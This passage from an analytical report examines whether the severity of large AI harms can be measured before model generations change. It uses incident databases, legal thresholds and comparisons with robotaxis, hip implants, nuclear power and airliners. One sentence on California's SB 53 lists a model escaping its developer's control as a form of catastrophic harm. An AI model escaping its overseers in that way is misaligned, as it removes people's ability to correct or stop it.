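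Even this shift has no agreed date. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress sped up by 90 percent in April 2024 on its own index, and by 40 percent in October 2024 in METR's series. If a regime lasts two years and an analyst misjudges its start by six months, about a quarter of its events could be assigned to the wrong regime.

The age of autonomous agents, which carry out a whole job instead of answering one question at a time, is even harder to date. In METR's January figures, the time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The age of agents therefore began in February 2025 if the threshold is one hour, but in November 2025 if it is four hours. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, researchers were letting models write code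 unattended for weeks in a test of whether they could rebuild existing programs.

A third shift may already have begun. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concludes that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to the research. If that is right, the period that began with reasoning models lasted only about 13 months.

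The public evidence is less clear. Epoch fits one straight line to the leading models' scores from September 2024 to June 2026, with no break in late 2025. In the same data, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose by about 13.5 points a year from October 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026. But Anthropic had released no higher-scoring model by 1 September, and extending the second period to that date lowers its rate to 17 points a year. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

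### Does a new model start a new regime?

General capability indexes average over many skills, but a particular harm may depend on only one. If no model can break into a hardened network, no criminal can use one to shut down a hundred hospitals at once. Once a model can, the largest possible loss from a single attack may grow suddenly, even if small attacks continue as before. The tail of the loss distribution could therefore start to change on the day a model is released.

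Something close to this happened with software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total from before the model's release. A process that people had recorded for years changed within two months. However, these disclosures mostly reflected the work of defenders. Anthropic's partners had used the model to find and fix flaws before its public release, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once it is fixed. The same ability could make the tail of cyberattack losses heavier or lighter, depending on whether attackers or defenders use it first.

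The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a technology affects the world as people build and adopt applications of it, which happens much more slowly than invention. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes can kill people, because hospitals, regulators and insurers demand evidence before they trust it. On this view, the potential for harm depends on how much access and authority people give to AI, which a new model does not immediately change.

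Attackers' aims may also change slowly. In Clauset and Gleditsch's study, terrorist groups' individual attacks became no deadlier as the groups gained experience. Criminals who want a ransom have little reason to destroy the company they expect to pay it, however capable their software becomes.

These arguments work best for uses that need approval, such as a hospital's diagnostic system, and less well for criminals, who can try a new model without anyone's permission. Closed models can also change quickly inside slow institutions, which can control what they let AI do for many years but have little control over which model does it. When a developer retires a model after 12 months, every business that built a product on it has to switch, even if it hasn't finished testing the replacement.

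### When generations overlap

Old models remain in use after new ones are released, so the harm recorded at any time comes from several generations. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. The median model holds first place for seven weeks, so two or three newer models will usually have taken first place by the time an open-weight model catches up with a former leader. Users who want a model without the developer's safeguards may only then have access to the older generation's capabilities.

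This overlap makes a changed tail much harder to detect. Suppose that large events involving older models have a tail index of 1, while those involving a new model have an index of 0.5. If the new model were responsible for every large event, the share exceeding 5,000 deaths would rise from 1 percent to 10 percent, and the detection formula would give a delay of 15 large events. If it is responsible for one in ten, the share rises to 1.9 percent, an average event provides 0.007 nats of evidence, and the delay is about 670 large events. If it is responsible for half, the delay is about 46.

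In the mixture, the change is hardest to detect among moderately large events, while the new model soon accounts for most of the very largest. If one large event in ten involves the new model, the share of events that exceed 500,000 deaths grows elevenfold, from 0.01 percent to 0.11 percent, and the new model accounts for more than nine in ten of them. A forecaster could therefore see an almost unchanged record even though the risk of the worst outcomes had grown tenfold.

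Incident reports that name the model would let an analyst test the new model's events separately, which would require about 15 of them. If a tenth of all large events involve the new model, the analyst would have to wait for 150 large events instead of 670. Investigators would have to establish which model was involved, which is difficult when an attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

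### From weeks to a decade

The table gives a lifetime for each definition. The last column shows the yearly rate of large events at which we would expect 15 within one regime, the number the formula requires for a fall in the tail index from 1 to 0.5.

| What ends the regime | Lifetime | What this assumes | Large events a year needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new leader on the Epoch index | 7 weeks | Every new leader changes how severe harms are | About 110 |
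| A clearly better model | 3 to 4 months | Severity changes with any measurable gain in general ability | About 50 |
| Tasks ten times as long | 12 to 18 months | Severity depends on how much work AI can do alone | 10 to 15 |
| Retirement of a closed model | 5 to 22 months | Harm comes from products that use the developer's service | 8 to 36 |
| A new way of working, such as reasoning | 1 to 2 years or more | Gradual improvements between shifts matter little | 8 to 15, or fewer |
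| A change in institutions, defences or attackers' aims | About 10 years | Society limits severity more than models do | 1.5 |

The ten years in the last row are a judgment based on how slowly earlier technologies spread, since nobody has measured such a regime for AI. Seven weeks is the least plausible lifetime for harm, because many changes of leader involve score differences smaller than the error in the index, and most users will not have switched models before the lead changes again. For cyberattacks, a lifetime between a few months and two years is more plausible, because one new ability can matter at once and attackers need no approval. For harms that require hospitals, power companies or armies to hand over control to AI, the lifetime could be several years or the full decade.

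The same release can therefore end one regime and leave another intact. An analyst who pools every kind of AI harm into a single record has to choose one lifetime for all of them, which will probably be wrong for most. Separate records avoid that problem, but each contains fewer large events.

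## Have AI systems caused enough large harms to reveal a change?

AI systems have probably not caused enough large harms to reveal a change. The public record since 2016 contains between zero and about five large-harm events, depending on how strictly an analyst attributes harm to AI. Detecting even a halved tail index requires about 15 such events, all from the same regime.

### The legal threshold

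The threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, comes from SB 53, a California law on the most powerful AI models. AGORA's text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm of that size in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

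An event can therefore be large enough and still fall outside the law's definition. If a frontier model gave hospitals wrong drug doses and 60 patients died, the harm would exceed the threshold but probably fit none of the three forms. Counting by size alone includes more events, but they are still scarce.

Other laws set different thresholds, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions. Under the European Union's AI Act, one death is enough for a "serious incident", even if the AI system led to it only indirectly. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's threshold instead (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). With a tail index of 1, half as many events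 reach 100 deaths as reach 50. If the same power law held all the way down to a single death, which is doubtful, the European threshold would capture about 50 times as many events as California's.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will be anonymised and aggregated, and the law exempts the individual incident reports from public-records requests. Outsiders may therefore learn the number of incidents but not the size of each, which they would need to estimate a tail index.

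### The disputed cases

No publicly known event up to December 2026 appears to meet California's full definition. Several disasters were large enough, but each leaves room to doubt that the system was AI, that it caused the harm, or that the harm was a single event.

By size, the clearest candidates are the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Many people would not call this software AI, because it followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data. Incident databases use looser criteria. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) includes an extract from the MIT AI Incident Tracker with a 2018 entry that fits the first crash. The entry lists airline passengers and crew as the victims and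 rates the physical harm 4 out of 5.

The monitoring group Airwars estimates that an Israeli air strike on a Hamas commander in Gaza in October 2023 killed more than 125 civilians. Israeli and American officials told The New York Times in 2025 that an AI tool for analysing phone calls had helped locate the commander. But officers decided to strike and chose the bombs, and nobody knows how many people would have died without the tool. The screening process in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* would exclude the case anyway, because it leaves out military uses.

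AI's role is even harder to isolate in Myanmar, where the army and its supporters killed thousands of Rohingya people in many villages over several weeks in 2017. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's ranking algorithms had amplified the hatred that preceded the killings, but there is no good estimate of how many people would have survived if Facebook had ranked posts differently.

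Whether Australia's Robodebt scheme caused a loss of more than US$1 billion depends on how loss is defined. From 2015 to 2019, the government automatically compared welfare payments with tax records and demanded money back. A court later found that it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. Only the amount claimed exceeds US$1 billion. The scheme also calculated debts by simple averaging, and the harm built up over years of separate letters.

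For chatbots, the main difficulty is deciding what counts as one event. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found 12 entries for 2025, which together covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 such conversations. Few if any of the entries describe more than one death. If one model contributed to 60 suicides in 60 homes, the deaths would enter the record of large harms only if they were counted as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

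The best-documented AI frauds are far below the $1 billion threshold. The 2025 paper *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a scam that took $25.6 million, about one thirty-ninth of that amount.

### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. In September 2026, the newest entries listed in its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* included reports of a police officer using licence-plate readers to track a woman and a medical transcription tool adding illegal drug use to a patient's record. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the same reports by severity, so it is not an independent count. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor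 groups news articles into events and also includes hazards, which have not yet caused harm.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and a third collection, then removed hazards and duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone. The paper also compared incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent. Almost every incident in these databases is therefore there because a journalist or a member of the public noticed it.

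News coverage can distort the estimated tail of the harm distribution as well as the number of events recorded. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news over-represent dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse harms. If an event's chance of entering the database rises with its size x in proportion to x^b, a true tail index of a appears in the data as a − b. For example, a true index of 1 appears as 0.7 when b = 0.3. If journalists began to favor large events more strongly, an analyst could detect a heavier tail even though AI had become no more dangerous.

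This distortion stops at the size where every event gets reported. People rarely miss an accident with more than 50 deaths, but they can easily miss AI's part in it. If investigators look for an AI cause mainly in the very largest disasters, the same formula applies to the events they attribute to AI.

### Why severity ratings do not give a tail index

The MIT tracker uses a language model to grade each incident. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model assigns one of five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm. The levels are ordinal, so they show that level 4 is worse than level 3 but not by how much, and a tail index depends on the size of those differences.

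A related scale, which MIT FutureTech used in a survey of experts, has numerical limits, but its bands are very wide. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 casualties, level 4 goes up to a million deaths, and level 5 covers everything beyond that. For financial losses, level 4 runs from $100 million to $10 billion. Both of California's thresholds fall inside a band, so an accident that killed 60 people would get the same rating as an accident that killed one.

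In principle, an analyst could still estimate the tail from the share of events in each band. Among events with at least 100 deaths, one in 10,000 kills more than a million people if the tail index is 1, and one in 100 does if it is 0.5. If the index falls from 1 to 0.5, an analyst who knows only whether each event passed a million deaths gains an average of 0.036 nats of information per event about the change, compared with 0.307 from exact death tolls. The detection delay then grows from 15 events to about 127, each of which would have to kill at least 100 people.

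Rating errors matter even more. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that the tool's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20 percent of incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, newer versions agree with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But if the tool wrongly rated just one in 1,000 level-4 events as level 5, false level-5 events would outnumber real ones by ten to one under the old tail.

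In the June 2026 export that Giudici and colleagues analysed, ten of 1,498 incidents have the top rating for direct financial harm, which means losses of $100 billion or more on MIT FutureTech's scale. Ten real losses of that size would settle whether AI has caused large harms, but mistaken ratings, different bands or a loose definition of loss are more likely explanations. A loose definition might, for example, include the fall of about $100 billion in Alphabet's market value in one day in February 2023, after its Bard chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement. But investors may also have been reacting to competition from Microsoft, and a fall in a share price destroys no property. Researchers would have to check each case before using it to estimate how likely extreme losses are.

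Harm ratings can also include near misses. An older scale in the AI Incident Database rates harm as severe if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so two incidents may have the same rating even if only one of them hurt anyone.

### A test on autonomous vehicles

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare news reports with a more complete record, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies methods that health agencies use to follow epidemics from incomplete data. It corrects for late reports, divides incidents by miles driven where possible, and looks for dates when the pattern changed.

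The monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database had almost no correlation (0.12) with the number of collisions in the official record, and shifting either series by up to six months did not make the correlation statistically significant. The same change-detection method found five changes in the official record and three in the database, with only two in common. After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero while news coverage rose. Someone who relied on the news would have wrongly concluded that the cars had become more dangerous.

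Abraham and colleagues also examined severity. Of 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe. The number of incidents stayed flat, but when the researchers gave more weight to worse incidents, they found a slight upward trend that fell just short of statistical significance. The three substantial incidents make up a sixth of the weighted total, so rating any of them differently could change the result.

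Those ratings come from a field that records impact on national security, not deaths, and fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018 were not among the severe cases. One of the three substantial incidents concerned claims that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The 96 percent figure therefore can't show that fatal accidents are rare. It is even less informative about the deadliest possible accidents, because a single car can seldom kill more than 50 people. A faulty update to an entire fleet could, but 75 mostly separate incidents provide little evidence about that risk.

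### Event rates and regime lifetimes

The two 737 MAX crashes, the Gaza strike, the killings in Myanmar and Robodebt are five possible large-harm events in the eleven years from 2016 to 2026, or about one every two years. The table shows the expected number of large events in one regime, calculated by multiplying that rate, and several assumed ones, by each of four regime lifetimes.

| Large events a year | 7 weeks | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
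|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 (all disputed cases) | 0.07 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 13 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |

Detecting a halved tail index takes 15 events. At 0.5 events a year, collecting that many would take 30 years, longer than any regime in the table lasts. At 3 a year, a five-year regime has about an even chance of producing 15, and a ten-year regime almost certainly would. At 10 a year, five years are ample but one year is usually too short. Even at 100 a year, a seven-week regime would produce only about 13 events, although 13 could be enough for a perfectly tuned test. Detecting a fall to 0.7 takes about 64 events. Only the ten-year regime is long enough for that at 10 events a year, but one year is enough at 100.

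Even the rate of 0.5 is generous. The five cases involve flight control, military intelligence, social-media ranking and simple arithmetic, so they hardly belong to one regime, and none of them involved a frontier model. Their harms also include both deaths and financial losses, so comparing their sizes requires a dollar value per casualty. California's threshold implicitly equates $1 billion with 50 casualties, or $20 million each, and an analyst who chose another value would get different sizes for the same events.

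The rate could rise, however. If large events started at 0.5 a year and doubled annually, as AI incidents of all sizes roughly did in the index that Trout and colleagues cite, the fifteenth would occur after about four and a half years. A five-year regime would then be just long enough for the analyst to detect the change, but by that point there would be about 11 large-harm events a year.

### What a quiet period shows

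With no large events at all, an analyst can still put an upper limit on the event rate. If events occur independently at a rate of λ a year, the probability of none in L years is e^(−λL). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

e^(−λL) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/L ≈ 3/L

At this standard, a quiet year therefore rules out only rates above about 3 a year. Seven quiet weeks rule out only rates above 22 a year, while five quiet years rule out rates above 0.6 a year and ten rule out rates above 0.3.

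A short period without large harms cannot rule out even a tenfold increase in their rate. Suppose the rate might have risen from 0.5 to 5 a year. A year without large harms is 90 times as likely at the lower rate, which is strong evidence against the increase. Seven weeks is the median model's time in first place, and seven weeks without large harms is only 1.8 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who began with even odds of the increase should still think it about 35 percent likely after those seven weeks.

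The bound also assumes that the record is complete and up to date. If a database captures only half of all large events, the bound after a year with no recorded events doubles from 3 to 6 a year. In Abraham and colleagues' data, reports of autonomous-vehicle incidents arrived 170 days late on average, so a seven-week period can appear free of incidents because the reports have not come in yet.

A period without large events puts an upper limit on how often they are likely to occur, but it adds no data on their size, so the estimate of the tail index doesn't change. Two technologies with equally clean records could differ greatly in how deadly their first large accident is likely to be.

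### When one event is enough

A sufficiently large change could be detected in fewer than 15 events. If the tail index fell from 1 to 0.2, an average event would provide 2.4 nats of evidence, and the formula would give a delay of only two events. Half of all large events would then kill more than 1,600 people, and one in ten would kill more than 5 million. At one large event every two years, two events would still take about four years, and a generation of AI capability may be over by then.

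A single enormous event could also give a forecaster who believed the index was 1 good reason to change their mind. In the test for a fall from 1 to 0.5, with the alarm level of 4.6, one event sets off the alarm if it kills more than 2 million people. With the lower alarm level of 2.2, about 16,000 deaths are enough. But most regimes with a heavier tail would not produce such an event. After a fall to 0.5, only about one large event in 18 kills more than 16,000 people, and one in 200 kills more than 2 million.

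A single event mainly shows what is possible. If an AI system caused an accident that killed 5,000 people, nobody could still argue that existing safeguards always stop such accidents before they become that deadly. An insurer who had assumed a maximum loss of 1,000 deaths would have to abandon that assumption, however rare such accidents are.

A single accident would reveal much less about how often to expect another. If one event occurs in a year, the 95 percent interval for the rate runs from one every 40 years to more than five a year. The event's size leaves the tail index similarly uncertain. For an event with 5,000 deaths and a threshold of 50, the 95 percent interval runs from almost 0 to 0.8. If the index is 0.2, about one in six events above the threshold would kill more than 500,000 people, compared with one in 1,600 if it is 0.8. A forecaster who has seen only the one accident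 has little basis for choosing between these values.

A second event could narrow these ranges, but people often change the conditions before it happens. Abraham and colleagues describe how Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018. The 737 MAX kept flying after its first crash, but regulators around the world grounded it within days of the second. The two flights had followed similar paths, and regulators acted on this evidence of a shared cause without waiting for enough crashes to estimate tail risk. The plane did not return to service in the United States for 20 months.

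Abraham and colleagues found that reports of deepfake incidents, adjusted for media attention and the availability of the tools, rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of their data. A period like this may last long enough for an analyst to measure the risk of its most extreme harms, but only because no one can withdraw software that thousands of people have already copied.

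## Have other technologies changed faster than their dangers could be measured?

Some technologies have changed faster than their dangers could be measured. Surgeons implanted about 93,000 copies of a faulty artificial hip before its maker recalled it, and researchers took 36 years to report that nuclear accidents had changed in severity. Airliners are the best counterexample, because each generation flies for decades and the industry records every crash. Self-driving cars fall in between. Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet, can already compare its cars with human drivers on serious injuries, but not yet on deaths.

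### Self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet must travel to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. Crashes in the United States then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe. The reasoning is the same as for the 3/L limit after a quiet period, with miles in place of years. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

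Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. An analyst needs to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20 percent. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock also pointed out that safer cars are harder to assess, because they produce fewer failures to count.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since covered much of the distance by carrying passengers. Waymo said in an earlier update that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet needs less than six weeks to drive as far as Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would in a year. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier. It calculates that they had 95 percent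 fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 58. For crashes with any injury, it calculates a reduction of 82 percent, or about 183 instead of 1,024.

Waymo has now driven close to 275 million miles, but Kalra and Paddock's threshold applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles stopped at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so this death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

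Waymo changed its software and vehicles while it collected these data. It pools the data from all versions because smaller groups would have too few crashes to compare reliably. Statisticians have ways to use some of the evidence from one software version to assess the next, but the published figures are simple totals. The 95 percent figure is therefore an average over many versions, weighted towards recent ones because the fleet has grown. Waymo judges each new release separately before it goes on the road, using its own tests and acceptance criteria.

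The road data could show that a single software release has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but probably not that it has fewer deaths. Human drivers would have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles on these streets, so roughly 14 million miles without one would show that a release is safer. Waymo drives that far in less than a month. Showing the same for deaths would take about 16 months, and few releases are likely to last that long.

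It is even harder to detect that a new software release is worse than the last one. At its current mileage and average crash rate so far, Waymo would have about 2.3 serious crashes a year. If a release doubled that rate, the company would expect four or five, but even at the old rate there is an 8 percent chance of five or more in a year. Waymo could have clear evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers and still be unable to tell from serious crashes whether its latest release had made them twice as dangerous.

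The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. Analysts have also objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). If the company expands to mountain roads in winter, the miles already driven become weaker evidence of safety, even if the software stays the same.

### Medical devices

In 1987 the British health economist Martin Buxton, who had helped evaluate heart transplants, observed that it is always too early to evaluate a new medical technology until suddenly it is too late. Other researchers now call this Buxton's law.

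When a surgical device is new, surgeons are still learning to use it and its maker is still changing the design, so supporters can dismiss a bad trial result as a test of an old version in inexperienced hands. Researchers call this the *moving target* problem. But if they wait for the design to settle, hospitals may have bought the device and surgeons may have become convinced that it works. Many surgeons will then refuse to assign patients at random, which rules out a randomised trial. The right time for an evaluation may therefore be very short, or may never come.

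DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling the ASR artificial hip in 2003. American regulators cleared a version in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial, because they accepted it as substantially equivalent to hips already on the market. Both surfaces of the joint were metal, and in many patients they shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. By the time DePuy recalled the ASR in August 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about one in eight had needed replacing within five years, compared with about 3 percent of ordinary artificial hips.

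This delay arose because many of the failures took years to appear, not because there were too few of them. One in eight of the 93,000 hips failed, more than 11,000 in all, and a trial with 200 patients in each group would have been large enough to detect the difference, with about 25 failures against 6. Adding more patients would not have made the failures appear sooner. Manufacturers often revise a device within about two years, so five-year results may describe a version that the maker has already replaced twice.

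Registries shortened the wait because they record which model each patient receives. Australia's registry showed an unusual failure rate as early as 2007, and DePuy withdrew the ASR there in late 2009, eight months before the worldwide recall. Without those records, each surgeon would have seen only a few failures and could not have told whether the design or chance was to blame.

### Nuclear power

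Nuclear power offers the closest precedent for measuring rare, extreme AI harms, because researchers have directly tested whether the severity of its accidents changed over time. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) compiled 174 accidents since 1946 and expressed the harm from each in dollars, counting every death as $6 million. To test for a change in severity, they compared accidents that cost more than $20 million, 44 from before 1980 and 59 from later.

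The median cost of an accident fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became heavier. Before 1980, the frequency of very costly accidents fell exponentially as cost rose. Afterwards, costs followed a power law with a tail index of about 0.55. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the industry's reforms after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, prevented many moderate accidents but not the extreme ones. In the journal version, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) calculate that Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in their data combined.

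Their first version appeared in April 2015, 36 years after Three Mile Island. Three years earlier, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, had looked for the same change in 99 accidents from an older database and found no significant difference in severity between periods. The data were too sparse to reveal the change in severity, but they did show that accidents had become about 70 percent less frequent after Chernobyl in 1986.

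Much of the 36-year delay came from the lack of a usable accident record. After 1980 there were about 1.7 accidents a year above the $20 million threshold, so the 15 events the detection formula requires to detect a halved tail index would have taken about nine years to accumulate. But the International Atomic Energy Agency published no historical list of accidents, and researchers had to build one from newspapers, company filings and official reports.

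The effect of the reforms after Fukushima could take even longer to measure. Wheatley and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it was too early to judge them, and expected only about one accident a year costing more than $20 million. If the reforms raised the tail index from 0.55 to 0.79, proportionally the same improvement as from 1 to 1.43, the formula gives a delay of 81 accidents, or about 81 years, and few of today's reactors will run that long.

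There are good reasons to doubt the 1979 result. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, acknowledge that the industry probably also began to report more accidents after Three Mile Island. Their statistical test compares whole distributions and is most sensitive near the middle, so fuller reporting of small accidents could explain part of the difference it detected. Results also depend on the database. Rose and Sweeting (2016) found that the industry had learned little or nothing from its accidents, depending on which of two accident lists they used.

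The sharpest criticism comes from two of the original researchers, Wheatley and Sornette, who built a database of about 900 events with new colleagues. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) describes it as "much higher quality" than the earlier one. The researchers object to counting accidents at weapons sites and experimental reactors alongside those at commercial plants. They also show that cost is a poor guide to danger. A 2007 earthquake shut the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan at a cost of at least $12.6 billion, although the event scored zero on the international safety scale. A 1999 accident at a Japanese fuel plant cost at most $300 million but killed two workers.

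The new cost estimates could undo the finding. They are $110 billion to $225 billion for Three Mile Island and $32 billion to $54 billion for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, mostly because other plants had to be refitted afterwards. Both events happened before 1980, so if the refits count as damage, the earlier period had a heavy tail too, and the contrast between the periods becomes much weaker. Wheatley and colleagues note that one could reasonably leave out the refits after Three Mile Island because they made reactors safer. More than 40 years after the supposed change, whether the data show it still depends on whether the refits are counted.

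The evidence on how often accidents happen is firmer. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) used near misses to estimate that the yearly chance of core damage at an American reactor fell about a hundredfold after 1979. They counted only five cases of core damage at commercial plants in 15,000 reactor-years worldwide.

### Jet airliners

Flying has become measurably safer within a decade. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. At about 35 million flights a year, that is roughly 50 fatal accidents in the first five-year period and 31 in the second. Even with more than 170 million flights in each period, the difference is barely statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

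The number of fatal airline accidents in a single year gives almost no evidence of whether flying is becoming safer. Airbus' *Aviation safety trends show need for continued vigilance* (2025) records no fatal accidents in 2023 and four in 2024, and the International Federation of Airworthiness gives three for 2025. If the underlying rate were a constant 2.3 a year, about one year in ten would have no fatal accidents, so these counts don't prove that safety improved sharply in 2023 or worsened in 2024.

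Comparisons between generations of aircraft are stronger because each generation flies for so long. The fourth began in 1988 with the Airbus A320, whose computers prevent pilots from exceeding safe limits of speed and angle. By the end of 2023, fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 257 million flights. Airbus' *Accident Rates* shows that their rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents was 90 percent lower than the third generation's. As a rough check, that many flights at IATA's recent rate would produce about 46 fatal accidents. If a quarter of those were from loss of control, that would be about 11, and a 90 percent reduction would leave about one. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

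Airbus sells the newer aircraft, and their safety record may also be partly due to better training or the airlines that buy them. But old and new jets fly in the same years, and every accident report identifies the aircraft type, so the older jets provide a comparison group. Overlap between generations of AI makes new models harder to assess, because incident reports often don't identify the model.

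A well-measured baseline also lets investigators draw conclusions from very few accidents. The 737 MAX had made somewhat more than half a million flights when a second one crashed in March 2019. At a baseline rate of one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights, the chance of two crashes by then was roughly 1 in 70. Those odds would have justified suspicion even if the two flights had not followed similar paths.

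However, these results all concern how often airliners crash. An airliner carries a few hundred people, which limits the deaths on board in any one crash. Aviation statisticians have therefore rarely needed to estimate heavy-tailed risks, in which a single event can outweigh all the others.

### What separates success from failure

The table compares the cases on the same three quantities and adds AI, using the figures for large-harm events and regime lifetimes from the previous sections.

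| Technology | Exposure a year | Serious events a year | Time between generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | About 200 million miles | About 2 crashes with death or serious injury | Weeks to months for software, years for vehicles |
| ASR hip | About 13,000 implants | About 1,700 early failures | About 2 years for a typical device |
| Nuclear power | About 400 reactor-years | About 1 accident above $20 million | Decades |
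| Jet airliners | 35 to 40 million flights | About 2 to 7 fatal accidents, depending on the aircraft counted | Decades |
| AI | No agreed unit | At most 0.5 large-harm events | 7 weeks to 10 years |

The amount a technology is used is a poor predictor of whether its danger can be measured before it changes. The number of serious events per generation matters more. The ASR had by far the fewest users and by far the most serious events, while Waymo's cars have about two serious crashes a year despite their enormous mileage. At the rates in the table, a generation of jets that lasts 30 years has at least 60 fatal accidents, but a release of Waymo's software will usually be replaced before its first serious crash.

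But the ASR hip implant had thousands of failures per generation, and the warning still came late. Enough events must also become visible before the generation ends. A plane crash is known within hours, whereas a hip implant's failure can take five years to become apparent. Someone must also keep a record that links each event to a specific model and to a measure of use. Such records existed for aviation and for hip implants in Australia, but not for nuclear power, where researchers spent decades reconstructing one.

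Waymo's analysts can also compare its cars with human drivers instead of an earlier generation of robotaxis, because police have recorded crashes for decades. They can therefore conclude from 271 million miles that the cars are safer than people, but they can't tell from the same miles whether this year's software is safer than last year's.

### How far the comparisons hold for AI

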